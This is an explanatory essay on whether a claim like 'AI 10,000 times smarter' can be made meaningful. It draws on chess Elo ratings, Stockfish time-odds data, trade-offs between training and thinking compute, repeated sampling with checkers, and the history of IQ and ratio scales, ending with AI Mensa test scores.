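### How knowledge shortens a search

Knowledge still matters, because a system that knows more often has less to work out. One of Aaronson's examples is the problem of fitting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each. A person who knows how to count sees at once that this is impossible, because there are more pigeons than holes. Many standard programs for logical puzzles, given the same problem as a long formula, don't use this general fact. They try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grows exponentially with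 the number of pigeons.

Knowledge can also make a pattern easier to describe. Hernández-Orallo gives the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. Anyone who knows the map can describe the sequence as the Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, and continue with Albania. Someone who doesn't know the map sees an arbitrary list of names and can't work out the next one, however clever they are.

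The computer scientist Leonid Levin put a number on this kind of saving. Levin's *universal search* looks for a program that solves a problem by running all possible programs in turn, giving the shorter ones more time. The search takes at most about

2^ℓ × *t*

steps, where ℓ is the length in bits of a program that solves the problem and *t* is the number of steps that program takes to run. Every additional bit doubles the search, so every bit that the searcher already knows halves it. Since 2¹³·³ is about 10,000, knowing just over 13 of the right bits makes the search 10,000 times shorter.

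A bicycle lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations. Someone who doesn't know the code may have to try them all, while someone who has it on a slip of paper needs one try. The second person can open the lock up to 10,000 times as fast without being any smarter. The advantage comes from having the right four digits, since someone with 38 terabytes of text but no clue to the code would still have 10,000 combinations to try.

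## Whether speed and numbers can replace better thinking

Enough time or enough people can make up completely for not knowing the code to a four-digit bicycle lock. One person can try all 10,000 codes, or 10,000 people with identical locks can each try a different one. It is less clear whether time and numbers can also replace better thinking.

*Quality of thought* is how good a system's thinking is when we hold speed and the number of copies fixed. To compare a machine's quality of thought with a person's, we would run a single copy of the machine, slow it down until it took as long over each step as the person, give both the same information and see which did better.

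*Superintelligence 5* offers no obvious way to express this quality as a multiple, but we may be able to do so indirectly by measuring how much longer the worse thinker needs to catch up. If a person needed 10,000 hours to match what the slowed-down machine did in one, "10,000 times smarter" would have a definite meaning. This works only if the worse thinker can always catch up given enough time, and if the extra time needed is about the same across tasks.

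### Vinge's dog

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity," a human-like mind running fast, from "strong superhumanity," which would involve more than speed. To illustrate, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At 10,000 times normal speed, those thousand years would take about five weeks.

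Vinge did think speed mattered. In the same passage he imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly, and concludes that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years. For the jailers, three of those years would last about a minute and a half.

The dog example is a question rather than an argument. The expected answer is no, which is surely right, because a dog has no language or notes in which to keep what it has worked out, so it would start its nine-hundredth year of thinking from about the same place as its first. Vinge suspected that something similar would eventually happen to people. He thought a mind that never grew would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

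Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence in *Superintelligence 5* rests on comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. A person who can't recognize faces, for example, doesn't learn to do so by looking at them for longer.

Bostrom also separates a system's *direct reach*, the tasks it is good at itself, from its *indirect reach*, which includes what it could do by first creating another kind of system. A fast mind and a better mind may have the same indirect reach, because the fast one could use its extra time to design the better one. Speed can lead to better thinking this way, but the new mind does that thinking. Not every fast mind could do this, since a dog's mind could not design a human one at any speed.

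These comparisons show that a gap in the quality of thinking has opened at least once, between other animals and people, but not that another gap is possible above us.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that there is. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, Deutsch gave one answer about hardware and another about software. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes related passages from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Put together, the argument has four premises:

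1. The brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. The hardware of two universal computers can therefore differ in only two ways that matter, speed and memory.
3. People are *universal explainers*, which means that they can come to understand anything that has an explanation.
4. People can add speed and memory from outside, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper and now do with computers.

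So a person and an AGI can have all the same kinds of thoughts. The AGI can be ahead only in speed or memory, and people can catch up by adding more of either.

Deutsch can agree with Vinge about the dog. He told Patel that animals run very sophisticated programs but can't create explanations, and that an ape could have a human intellect if somebody rewired its neurons to carry the human program. On this view, making an ape think faster wouldn't help, because it has the wrong software. So Deutsch accepts one large difference in quality, between minds that can create explanations and minds that can't, and rejects any further one.

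Readers of the book passages object to the first premise because a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. This is correct but weakens the premise only slightly, since people can store information in notebooks and make more when they run out.

The third premise is more doubtful. Deutsch defends it against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that this amounts to saying the world has no explanation, which he compares to appealing to the supernatural. But a fact could have a good explanation that is too long or complicated for any person to understand.

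Patel raised a more practical objection. In an American literacy survey, more than a fifth of adults scored at a level where people can't find the expiry date on a driver's license, and Patel doubted that all of them could learn quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they could, apart from people with brain damage, if they first acquired the culture that physics depends on. This may be true of many of them. But if every failure to understand something is attributed to missing culture, no observation of people could disprove the premise.

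Deutsch could reply that an explanation too long to take in is only a problem of memory, which brings us to the fourth premise. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain, and a person with a pencil performs one. The person would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to work through one second of the machine's thinking. Someone who started at the Big Bang would by now have covered a little over seven minutes of that thinking. Writing down one digit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, at 2,000 digits to a page, would also take a stack of paper about 5,000 kilometers high.

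Deutsch argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to make our own thinking just as fast. But how we use it matters a lot, because a person who reads out a chess program's moves can beat the world champion without understanding why any of them are good. Block's Jones doesn't need to understand the moves either when he copies them from one grandmaster to play against another. A commenter on the book passages points out that a kindergartner can carry out the steps of formal logic with no idea what they are for. The same commenter allows that hardware joined seamlessly to the brain could let a future self understand anything, but doubts that self could explain it to the present one.

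### Possible in principle

Deutsch's argument is about what people could think given unlimited time and memory. He acknowledges this, noting that some route-planning problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. But the claim that AI will be much smarter than people is about what each can do in the time available.

Universality also doesn't distinguish between machines that obviously differ in intelligence. A home computer from 1980 is as universal as a modern one if somebody keeps supplying it with storage. In principle it could run the best model of 2026, but it would take far longer than a human lifetime to produce the first word.

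It makes sense to treat a large enough difference in resources as a difference in kind. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book, and writing down a thousand-digit number with counting up to it. The tasks in each pair differ only in quantity, but anyone can do the first and nobody will ever finish the second.

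Deutsch's distinction between hardware and software also suggests that the quality of thinking might lie in the software. Two programs can run on the same computer for the same length of time, and one can still give much better answers. Chess players and programmers have measured such differences for decades.

### What a chess rating measures

Chess is convenient because a clock fixes the thinking time and the results show who played better. The standard measure is the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, then

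expected score of the stronger player = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or 0.91, so the players should share the points in the ratio 10 to 1. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by 10.

The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The United States Chess Federation chose 1500 for an average club player, and Levanzov (2026) points out in *The origin and accuracy of ELO rating* that shifting every rating by the same amount would change nothing essential. Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 is twice a rating of 1441, but if the federations added 1,000 points to every rating, his would be only about 1.6 times the other.

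"10,000 times better at chess" could mean a 10,000-to-1 ratio of expected scores, which corresponds to a lead of 1,600 rating points, or four steps of 400. At his peak, Carlsen had that lead over an ordinary amateur rated 1282. By the formula, the amateur would draw about one game in 5,000 and lose the rest.

Nobody is likely to play those games, and there are reasons to doubt the formula for rating gaps that large. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked it against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and found it largely accurate, but players facing much higher-rated opponents did somewhat better than it predicts. In nearly 100,000 games between computer programs, the lower-rated side did worse than predicted. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 therefore depends on whether people or programs are playing, as well as on their ratings.

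### How much extra time a weaker player needs

Extra time helps people a great deal in very fast chess games. *Accuracy And Ratings On Chess.com*, one user's analysis, suggests that having five minutes per game instead of three improves players' accuracy by the equivalent of about 150 rating points. But the same analysis casts doubt on a simple exchange rate between time and rating points. Accuracy rose by about as much again when players got three minutes plus two seconds per move, although those games take less time on average than five-minute ones. Some of the first gain therefore probably came from not having to rush at the end, rather than from thinking more.

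At the highest level of chess, the benefit of extra time can disappear. In the 2018 world championship, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve slow games, then played a tiebreak with a quarter of the time. Carlsen won it 3–0, and according to *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), he plausibly played better than in the slow games. Three games are too few to prove much, but this is not what we would expect if having four times as long made a player much stronger.

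Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied 24.6 million chess positions from amateur games online. Each position had at most six pieces on the board, and computers have worked out the result of perfect play for all such positions. They counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than either the player's rating or the time left.

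Anderson and colleagues also found that extra time helped stronger players more than weaker ones. If this holds generally, it is harder to replace skill with time, because giving both players more time widens the gap between them. A weaker player could use extra time to catch up only if the stronger player didn't get more time too.

Chess programs allow a cleaner test, since testers can give one side any amount of extra time. Version 14 of Stockfish, a leading program, came out in 2021, and version 17 came out in 2024. The project's page *Useful data* reports how much more time the old version needs to play as well as the new one. When the new version has about ten seconds for the whole game, the old one needs six times as long. When the new version has about a minute, the old one needs 16 times as long. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the testers stopped at eight times, with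 the new version still ahead.

Three years of better programming were therefore worth a factor of 6 in very fast games and about 16 in slower ones. Even with the same programs, game and rules, no single multiple describes how much better the new version thinks. The factor rises with the time available, which fits what Anderson and colleagues found in people.

Part of Stockfish's improvement comes from ignoring bad moves sooner. To search to a depth of 49 half-moves from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. The newer version reaches that depth partly by skipping lines that the older one would have checked, so the 338-fold difference doesn't measure how much stronger it is.

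The same page compares speed with numbers. In one-minute games, eight times the thinking time made a version of Stockfish 218 points stronger. Eight *threads*, which search at the same time and share what they find, made it 179 points stronger. Numbers helped nearly as much as speed, probably because a chess search is easy to divide among threads.

*Time odds matches*, a set of 35,750 games, shows how the value of extra time changes with a program's strength. In each match, a program played against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. The gains below are in Elo points.

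| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Multiplying the thinking time by 10,000 means doubling it a little over 13 times. If every later doubling added as many points as the last one in the table, Fruit would gain about 1,500 points and Stockfish 14 about 320.

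Fruit could then make up the 1,000 points between the two programs with about 500 times as much time. But most of the stronger programs gain less from each doubling as they get more time. If Fruit's gain fell to 50 points per doubling, it would need 20 doublings, or about a million times as much time. The matches didn't test whether Fruit's gains would shrink this way, so either figure could be right.

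Stockfish 14's gains are small partly because chess limits how much better play can improve a score. It drew between 83% and 89% of its games against a slower version of itself, and if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, more thinking can't raise its score much further. In a contest without such a limit, the same improvement might produce a much larger lead.

In chess, enough time can in principle make up for any lack in quality of thinking, because a program that followed every line to the end of the game would play perfectly. But there are far more possible games of chess than atoms in the observable universe, so even the fastest computers have to judge which lines to ignore.

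### Kasparov against the World

The best-known attempt to replace quality with numbers began in June 1999, when Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, started a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had 24 hours to vote on each move, and the team played the move with the most votes. Four young players published recommendations, and many voters discussed them on a forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

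Having many voters did help. An amateur rated 1500 could have expected one draw in about 1,200 games against Kasparov, who was rated 2851. Together, the voters kept the game close until the endgame. On move 10 they played a new idea suggested by Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, who was 15. It led to a position Kasparov found very hard to judge. He said afterwards that no other game had taken him so much effort.

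But most of the World's strength seems to have come from a small number of good analysts, whose work reached everyone else through the forum. Another 50,000 amateurs would have added votes but few new ideas. Voting also picks the most popular move, which is the best one only if enough voters can recognize it. Near the end, Krush's advice for one move reached the website late, and the voters chose a worse move without it, though Kasparov was probably already winning.

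The World also had much more time than usual, and some of its members used chess programs, so the game didn't test the effect of numbers alone. *Superintelligence 5* questions what numbers contribute even when a group does well. Groups benefit from members with different approaches, but a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

### Trading training for thinking time

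AI developers face a similar choice between spending compute on training a better model and spending it on letting the same model think for longer. How much longer the same model would have to think to match the better one is another possible measure of quality in units of time.

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how much training compute can replace compute used during play. He tested programs that learned the board game Hex by playing against themselves. A program trained with ten times the compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the compute during the game. This reduction had a limit, because a program has to evaluate the position at least once to choose a move.

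Developers now train language models to reason with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord used charts OpenAI had published for its o1 and o3 models to estimate how the gains from more of this training compare with the gains from more thinking per problem. On a mathematics contest for high school students, 100 times as much thinking raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times the training compute.

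Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as tripling its thinking. This is consistent with OpenAI's use of roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, since o1 could match o3 on several tests by writing about three times as many tokens. For the main stage of training, in which a model learns from text, Ord roughly estimated that 100 times the compute helps as much as 1,000 times the thinking.

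| Kind of training | 10 times the training is worth | 10,000 times the training is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hex programs, by self-play | 15 times the thinking | about 50,000 times |
| Language models, on text | about 30 times the thinking | about 1 million times |
| Language models, by reinforcement learning | about 3 times the thinking | about 100 times |

The last column assumes that each rate holds over a factor of 10,000. The charts cover about that range for reinforcement learning, but for training on text it is a long extrapolation. Even so, the differences are too large to come from rounding. Ten thousand times the training could be equivalent to anywhere from 100 to a million times the thinking, and developers have no conversion rate that holds for training in general.

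Ord also separated two effects of reinforcement learning. The training made models only somewhat better at answering at a fixed length. The larger gain came from letting them use chains of thought about 30 times as long while staying coherent. Ord concluded that developers were mostly giving models more time rather than making them more intelligent, and expected progress to slow as a result. However, progress seems to have sped up, at least at Anthropic.

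Ord is right that, by the definition of quality used here, only the gain at a fixed length counts directly. But using 30 times as much thought productively is also an ability. GPT-2 couldn't have done it, and a dog would gain nothing from a thousand years of thinking. Better thinkers seem to gain more from extra time, so it is hard to say how much of o1's success came from time and how much from quality.

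One argument that very long thinking can't replace better thinking draws on experience with people. If a capable mathematician solves a problem in a month, someone who has failed at it for 20 years probably won't solve it in 40. A reply is that doubling the time is an unfair test when each gain requires multiplying it by a large factor. A fairer test would be whether someone who fails in 100 months would succeed in 10,000, but this can't be tested on people because 10,000 months is about 833 years.

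### Ten thousand tries

Developers can also run the same model on a problem many times and keep the best answer, which they call *repeated sampling*. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
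| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can measure a model's advantage on a problem by how many times more attempts a weaker model needs, on average, to solve it. If one model succeeds once in 100 tries and another once in a million, the weaker model needs 10,000 times as many attempts. This ratio depends on the problem. On an easier one, where the models succeed 100% and 50% of the time, the weaker model needs only twice as many. If the weaker model has no chance of solving a problem, no number of attempts will be enough.

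METR tested models on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended AI research tasks. According to a post by METR staff, *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr, 2026), they expected the scores of models such as o1-preview to level off after a few attempts, but the scores kept rising when METR collected more data. A single attempt usually stalled after a while, so the steady gains came from starting again and keeping the best result.

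That was possible because an agent can usually see its score while it works on a RE-Bench task. According to joelbkr, METR doesn't yet know where the limits are, but large software projects that can be divided into parts seem suitable, as do experiments that benefit from trying many cheap options. Many published scores may therefore be too low. On one set of machine learning problems, a human would need a few hours of work, worth hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

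Even when repetition brings steady gains, they are much smaller than the number of attempts suggests. If the scores of single attempts follow a bell curve, the best of 100 attempts will be about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average, and the best of 10,000 will be about 3.9 above it. Making 100 times as many attempts therefore raises the best score by only about 1.4 standard deviations.

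Everything so far depends on somebody being able to tell which attempt is best. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts with and without a way to check them. They had a model fix real software bugs, using each program's tests to check whether a fix worked. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. They also sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem on a set of mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for more than 95% of the problems, but common ways of choosing an answer without a checker stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

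Taking the most common answer fails when a model favors a wrong one, and drawing more samples doesn't help. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a small sample might favor the right one by luck, but with 10,000 samples the wrong one is practically certain to be the most common. The voters who faced Kasparov had the same difficulty whenever a tempting move was a mistake.

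An imperfect checker also limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a model finds the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. Ten thousand attempts will produce, on average, one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass. Picking one of those eleven at random gives a 9% chance of being right. Making a million attempts won't improve that chance, because right answers and accepted wrong ones increase in the same proportion, so only a better checker or a better model will help.

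For some problems, solutions can be checked almost perfectly. Anyone can multiply two numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, and the proof-checking program Lean can confirm a proof that no person could have found. Computer scientists write P for the problems a computer can solve efficiently and NP for those whose solutions it can check efficiently. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* reports that essentially all specialists assume they do. If they do differ, there are problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently but cannot find efficiently.

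An answer that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Without good judgment about where to look, the chance that any one attempt succeeds, *p*, may be so small that even a trillion attempts would probably fail. In other fields, checking is slow, expensive or impossible. A surgeon can't perform an operation 10,000 times on one patient and keep the best result, and a diplomat who sends 10,000 versions of a letter must deal with all the replies.

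## What IQ can and cannot say about machines

Outside games such as chess, the best-known number for how well somebody thinks is IQ, short for *intelligence quotient*. A quotient is the result of a division, and the first IQ scores were ratios. Modern scores aren't ratios, but they keep the name and the average of 100.

### Mental age

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their intelligence test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. They later sorted its questions by the age at which most children could answer them. A child who did as well as the average ten-year-old had a *mental age* of ten, whatever the child's actual age. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and in 1916 Lewis Terman of Stanford University multiplied the result by 100:

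ratio IQ = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age.

When IQ was a ratio of mental age to actual age, a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. The score meant that the child performed like someone twice its age, but it doesn't follow that a ten-year-old is twice as intelligent as a five-year-old.

The formula does not work for adults, because test performance stops rising with age. An average 40-year-old does about as well as an average 20-year-old, so the formula could give an ordinary 40-year-old an IQ of 50. Terman avoided this by treating everyone over 16 as 16. Under that rule, an adult with an IQ of 10,000 would need a mental age of 1,600, which has no meaning because there are no 1,600-year-olds to test.

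In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone called mental age a failure as a concept. He argued that both definitions psychologists were using led to ambiguities. The mental age for a score was either the age at which that score is average or the average age of the people who get it. Suppose a seven-year-old does as well as the average 14-year-old. The first definition gives the child a mental age of 14 and an IQ of 200. But most people who get that score are adults, and if the average age of everyone who gets it is 35, the second definition gives the child an IQ of 500.

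### Turning a rank into a score

In 1939 the psychologist David Wechsler published a test for adults that used a different kind of score, the *deviation IQ*. Testers give the test to a large sample of people, rank the results within each age group, and find where each rank would fall on a normal curve, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes people's heights. The score is then

deviation IQ = 100 + 15 × *z*,

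where *z* is the number of standard deviations (SDs) above the average that matches the person's rank. Someone who does better than 84% of people of the same age is one SD above average and gets 115. Someone who does better than 97.7% is two SDs above and gets 130.

This conversion is enough for most of what people have used IQ tests for. Crump Lab's *Intelligence Testing* describes how researchers supplied the early tests to officials who made decisions for institutions and governments. An official choosing among applicants needs to know who ranks above whom, not whether one is twice as intelligent as another.

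The average of 100 and the SD of 15 are conventions that keep the new scores close to the old ones. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, once used an average of 500 and an SD of 100. On that scale, people with IQs of 100 and 200 would score 500 and 1,167, so the higher score would be 2.3 times the lower one rather than twice. An IQ of zero is 6.7 SDs below the average, as far below as 200 is above, and does not mean a complete lack of intelligence.

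The normal curve gives the share of people who should reach each score.

| IQ | SDs above average | People who should score this high |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 156 | 3.7 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 195 | 6.3 | about 1 in 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | about 1 in 76 billion |
| 1,000 | 60 | about 1 in 10⁷⁸⁴ |
| 10,000 | 660 | about 1 in 10⁹⁴⁵⁹³ |

If "10,000 times smarter" meant "smarter than 10,000 people", an IQ of about 156 would be enough, and about 800,000 people alive today should have an IQ that high. The smartest of eight billion people should have an IQ of about 195. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and only one or two of them should have reached 200. An IQ of 1,000 would be expected in only one of about 10⁷⁸⁴ people, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so there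 is no population in which anyone could hold that rank.

The rarity of very high IQ scores is calculated from the formula for the normal curve, and nobody has observed it. The fourth edition of Wechsler's adult test, published in 2008, has a top score of 160, which about one person in 32,000 should reach. Its publisher set the scores by testing 2,200 people, probably none of whom would have scored that high, so even 160 is an extrapolation.

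### An IQ of 10,000

Before Son started predicting AI 10,000 times smarter than people, he predicted AI with an IQ of 10,000 in a February 2017 speech at the Mobile World Congress, a telecommunications conference in Barcelona. Reports of the IQ figure differ. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported that Son expected a computer within three decades to have an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average human", which would be 100,000. Another Fortune (2017) article from the same day gives 10,000, compared with 100 for the average human. The Japan Times (2017) also gives 10,000, for a single chip.

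The figure of 10,000 is almost certainly right, because Son repeated it that October in Saudi Arabia. *AI Will Have IQ of 10,000 in About 30 Years* (Liao, 2017) reports that he also put the average IQ at 100 and a genius's at 200. So 10,000 was a score in 2017, equal to 100 times the average. By 2023 it had become a multiple, which would turn an IQ of 100 into a score of one million.

Total Telecom (2017) reports some of the reasoning behind the forecast. Son put the number of neurons in a brain at 30 billion. He expected a processor to have more transistors than that by 2018, and 30 times more in 30 years. But even if a chip with as many transistors as a brain has neurons had an IQ of 100, and IQ then rose in proportion to transistors, the predicted IQ would be about 3,000.

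A more basic problem is that a deviation IQ indicates only rank. A machine that beat all eight billion people on a test would get an IQ of about 195, whether it won narrowly or by an enormous margin. So no test result could show whether Son's forecast had come true.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that "a certain future AI will have an IQ of 6,455: then what?" He answers that we would have no idea what it could do. IQ scores are informative about people because we have data on how the scores relate to practical outcomes. People with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel in school. Nobody has such data for a score of 6,455. Bostrom adds that the AI might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, since it could consist of special-purpose programs that are superb at typical test questions and not much else.

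He is right, and he could also have questioned his example's assumption that somebody could establish the score. A score of 6,455 is 424 standard deviations above the average, so no ranking of people could produce it. Testers could extend the scale upward by using harder and harder questions instead of ranks, but its points would no longer be IQ points in the usual sense.

### Thurstone's absolute zero

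Some psychologists have tried to measure human intelligence on a scale with a true zero, which IQ lacks. Thurstone made the most direct attempt in a 1928 paper. He used a method for putting different age groups on one scale, which he had published in 1925 in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*.

The method assumes that ability follows a normal curve within each age group. If half of all seven-year-olds can answer a question, its difficulty matches the average seven-year-old's ability. If 84% of eight-year-olds can answer the same question, it is one SD below their average. Suppose only 0.6% of seven-year-olds and 16% of eight-year-olds can answer a harder question. That question is 2.5 SDs above the seven-year-olds' average and one SD above the eight-year-olds'. The distance between the two questions is therefore 2.5 of the seven-year-olds' SDs but only 2 of the eight-year-olds',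 so the eight-year-olds' SD must be 1.25 times as large.

Thurstone had already used such comparisons to criticize other scales. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* (1927), he argued that a measure of spread can't serve as a unit of measurement because it changes with age. In 1928 he used these changes to find an absolute zero for intelligence. In data from several tests, the spread grew in a straight line as the average rose, so he extended the line back to the point where the spread was zero. He took this point as the absolute zero, reasoning that nobody can have less than no intelligence, so if the average is zero, everyone must be at zero, with no spread. His growth curves reached that point at around the time of birth.

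In the invented numbers above, if we use the seven-year-olds' SD as the unit, the average rises by 1.25 and the SD by 0.25 between the ages of seven and eight. The SD therefore falls by 0.2 for each unit the average falls, and it reaches zero five units below the average seven-year-old. Measured from that point, the average seven-year-old has 5 units of intelligence and the average eight-year-old has 6.25, or 25% more.

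If the reasoning holds, this is a real ratio scale. The SD is always a fifth of the average, so someone with an IQ of 130, two SDs above average, has 1.4 times the average intelligence. The smartest of eight billion people has about 2.3 times the average. A machine with 10,000 times the average would be about 50,000 SDs above it. Thurstone's real data would give different figures, but people differ by small multiples on any scale of this kind, where one SD is a sizable fraction of the average.

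In 1964 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom drew partly on Thurstone's scale to argue that children develop half of their mature intelligence by age four. This claim makes sense only if intelligence has a true zero.

However, there are several good objections to this calculation. A spread of zero doesn't imply an amount of zero, since nearly everyone has ten fingers. The calculation also extends a line to ages far below those of the children who took most of the tests. And the result depends on the choice of scale. If we replace each amount of intelligence with its logarithm, the spread becomes about the same at every age and never reaches zero. We can't determine from the test answers alone which scale is right.

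In the 1980s, some testers used newer statistical methods to put school achievement tests on a common scale, and found that the spread of scores shrank from grade to grade. If Thurstone's reasoning applied to those scales, zero would lie above the oldest students.

The psychologist Nancy Bayley (1949) tested the same small group of children from birth to age 18 and wanted one test, in absolute units, that covered the whole period. Psychologists had repeatedly tried and failed to produce one, and Bayley thought the nature of intellectual growth probably made it impossible. A baby shows its ability by following a light or reaching for a cube, and a teenager by explaining words, so there may be no single quantity that both have in different amounts.

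### Jensen's milliseconds

Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that reaction times could give research on mental ability the ratio scale that IQ scores can't, because time is a physical quantity with a true zero. His 2006 book *Clocking the Mind* presents the argument most fully.

In Jensen's best-known experiment, a person rests a finger on a home button in front of a half-circle of lights. When one lights up, the person presses the button beside it. The apparatus records how long the finger takes to leave the home button, which is the time needed to react. This time grows with the number of lights that might come on:

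reaction time = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n*),

where *n* is the number of lights, *a* is the time with only one light, and *b* is the extra time for each doubling.

Jensen did show that a measure as simple as reaction time is related to IQ. In 2001 Ian Deary and colleagues reported that, among 900 Scots who took the tests in their fifties, the correlation between IQ-type scores and reaction time with four choices was −0.49, so people with faster reactions tended to score higher. This is a strong result for a task that requires almost no knowledge, but reaction time accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores.

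Critics also disputed what the experiment measured. In 1984 the psychologist Langdon Longstreth pointed out that Jensen's volunteers always started with one light and moved on to more, so the effect of practice could not be separated from the effect of extra choices. Eight lights also take up more of the visual field than one, so part of the extra time could have come from looking rather than thinking.

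Even perfect timings would give only ratios of speed, not of intelligence. Suppose two people both have an *a* of 280 milliseconds, but one has a *b* of 20 and the other a *b* of 40. With eight lights, or three doublings, they react in 340 and 400 milliseconds. The faster person is 1.18 times as fast by total time and twice as fast by the time each doubling adds.

Reaction time is useless as a measure of machine intelligence. If people take about 350 milliseconds to react, a machine 10,000 times as intelligent would have to react in 35 millionths of a second, which a cheap microchip connected to a light sensor can do.

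### Models on the Mensa test

The IQ scores that newspapers report for AI models mostly come from Tracking AI, an independent website that gives models two sets of puzzles. One is a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. It has 35 puzzles, each showing a pattern of shapes with one missing. The other is an *offline test* that Tracking AI has not published, so that models are less likely to have seen its questions in training.

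CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public Norwegian test and 116 on an offline test, both averaged over seven runs. About one person in 120 reaches 136, and one in seven reaches 116. The public questions may have been in the model's training data, which would explain the 20-point gap, or the offline test may be harder relative to its norms.

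Scores have since risen on both. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that in July 2026, versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test, the first models to exceed 130. Claude 5 Fable scored 130. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got the maximum of 151 on the Norwegian test. DoNews' *ClaudeFable5.1* puts the best AI score two and a half years earlier at 64. NetEase's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026) reports that 151 is higher than 99.97% of people's scores, which agrees with the normal curve.

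The rise in IQ score from 64 to 151 took AI from below 99% of people to above 99.97% of them, on one kind of puzzle. It doesn't mean that AI became 2.4 times smarter, even though 151 is about 2.4 times 64.

How a model takes the test also affects its score. Tracking AI gives text-only models a description of each puzzle in words. The description already identifies the shapes and their positions, which a person has to do by eye. In Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), text-only models had the ten highest scores, ahead of every model that had to look at the pictures. ETtoday reports that the version of GPT-5.6 that uses images also scored 136, so the gap has closed for at least one model. People also have a 25-minute limit on the Norwegian test, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a model.

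Other projects estimate models' IQs in different ways. VentureBeat describes the website AI IQ, which estimates IQs for more than 50 models and places them on a human bell curve. Some business users praised it for making a confusing market easier to understand, while some researchers called it misleading. PsyPost reports on a study in which the smallest models, with about seven billion adjustable values, scored the equivalent of 89 to 110, and the largest scored 111 to 131. Those scores would make some of the smallest models about as intelligent as an average adult, which nobody who has worked with both would believe.

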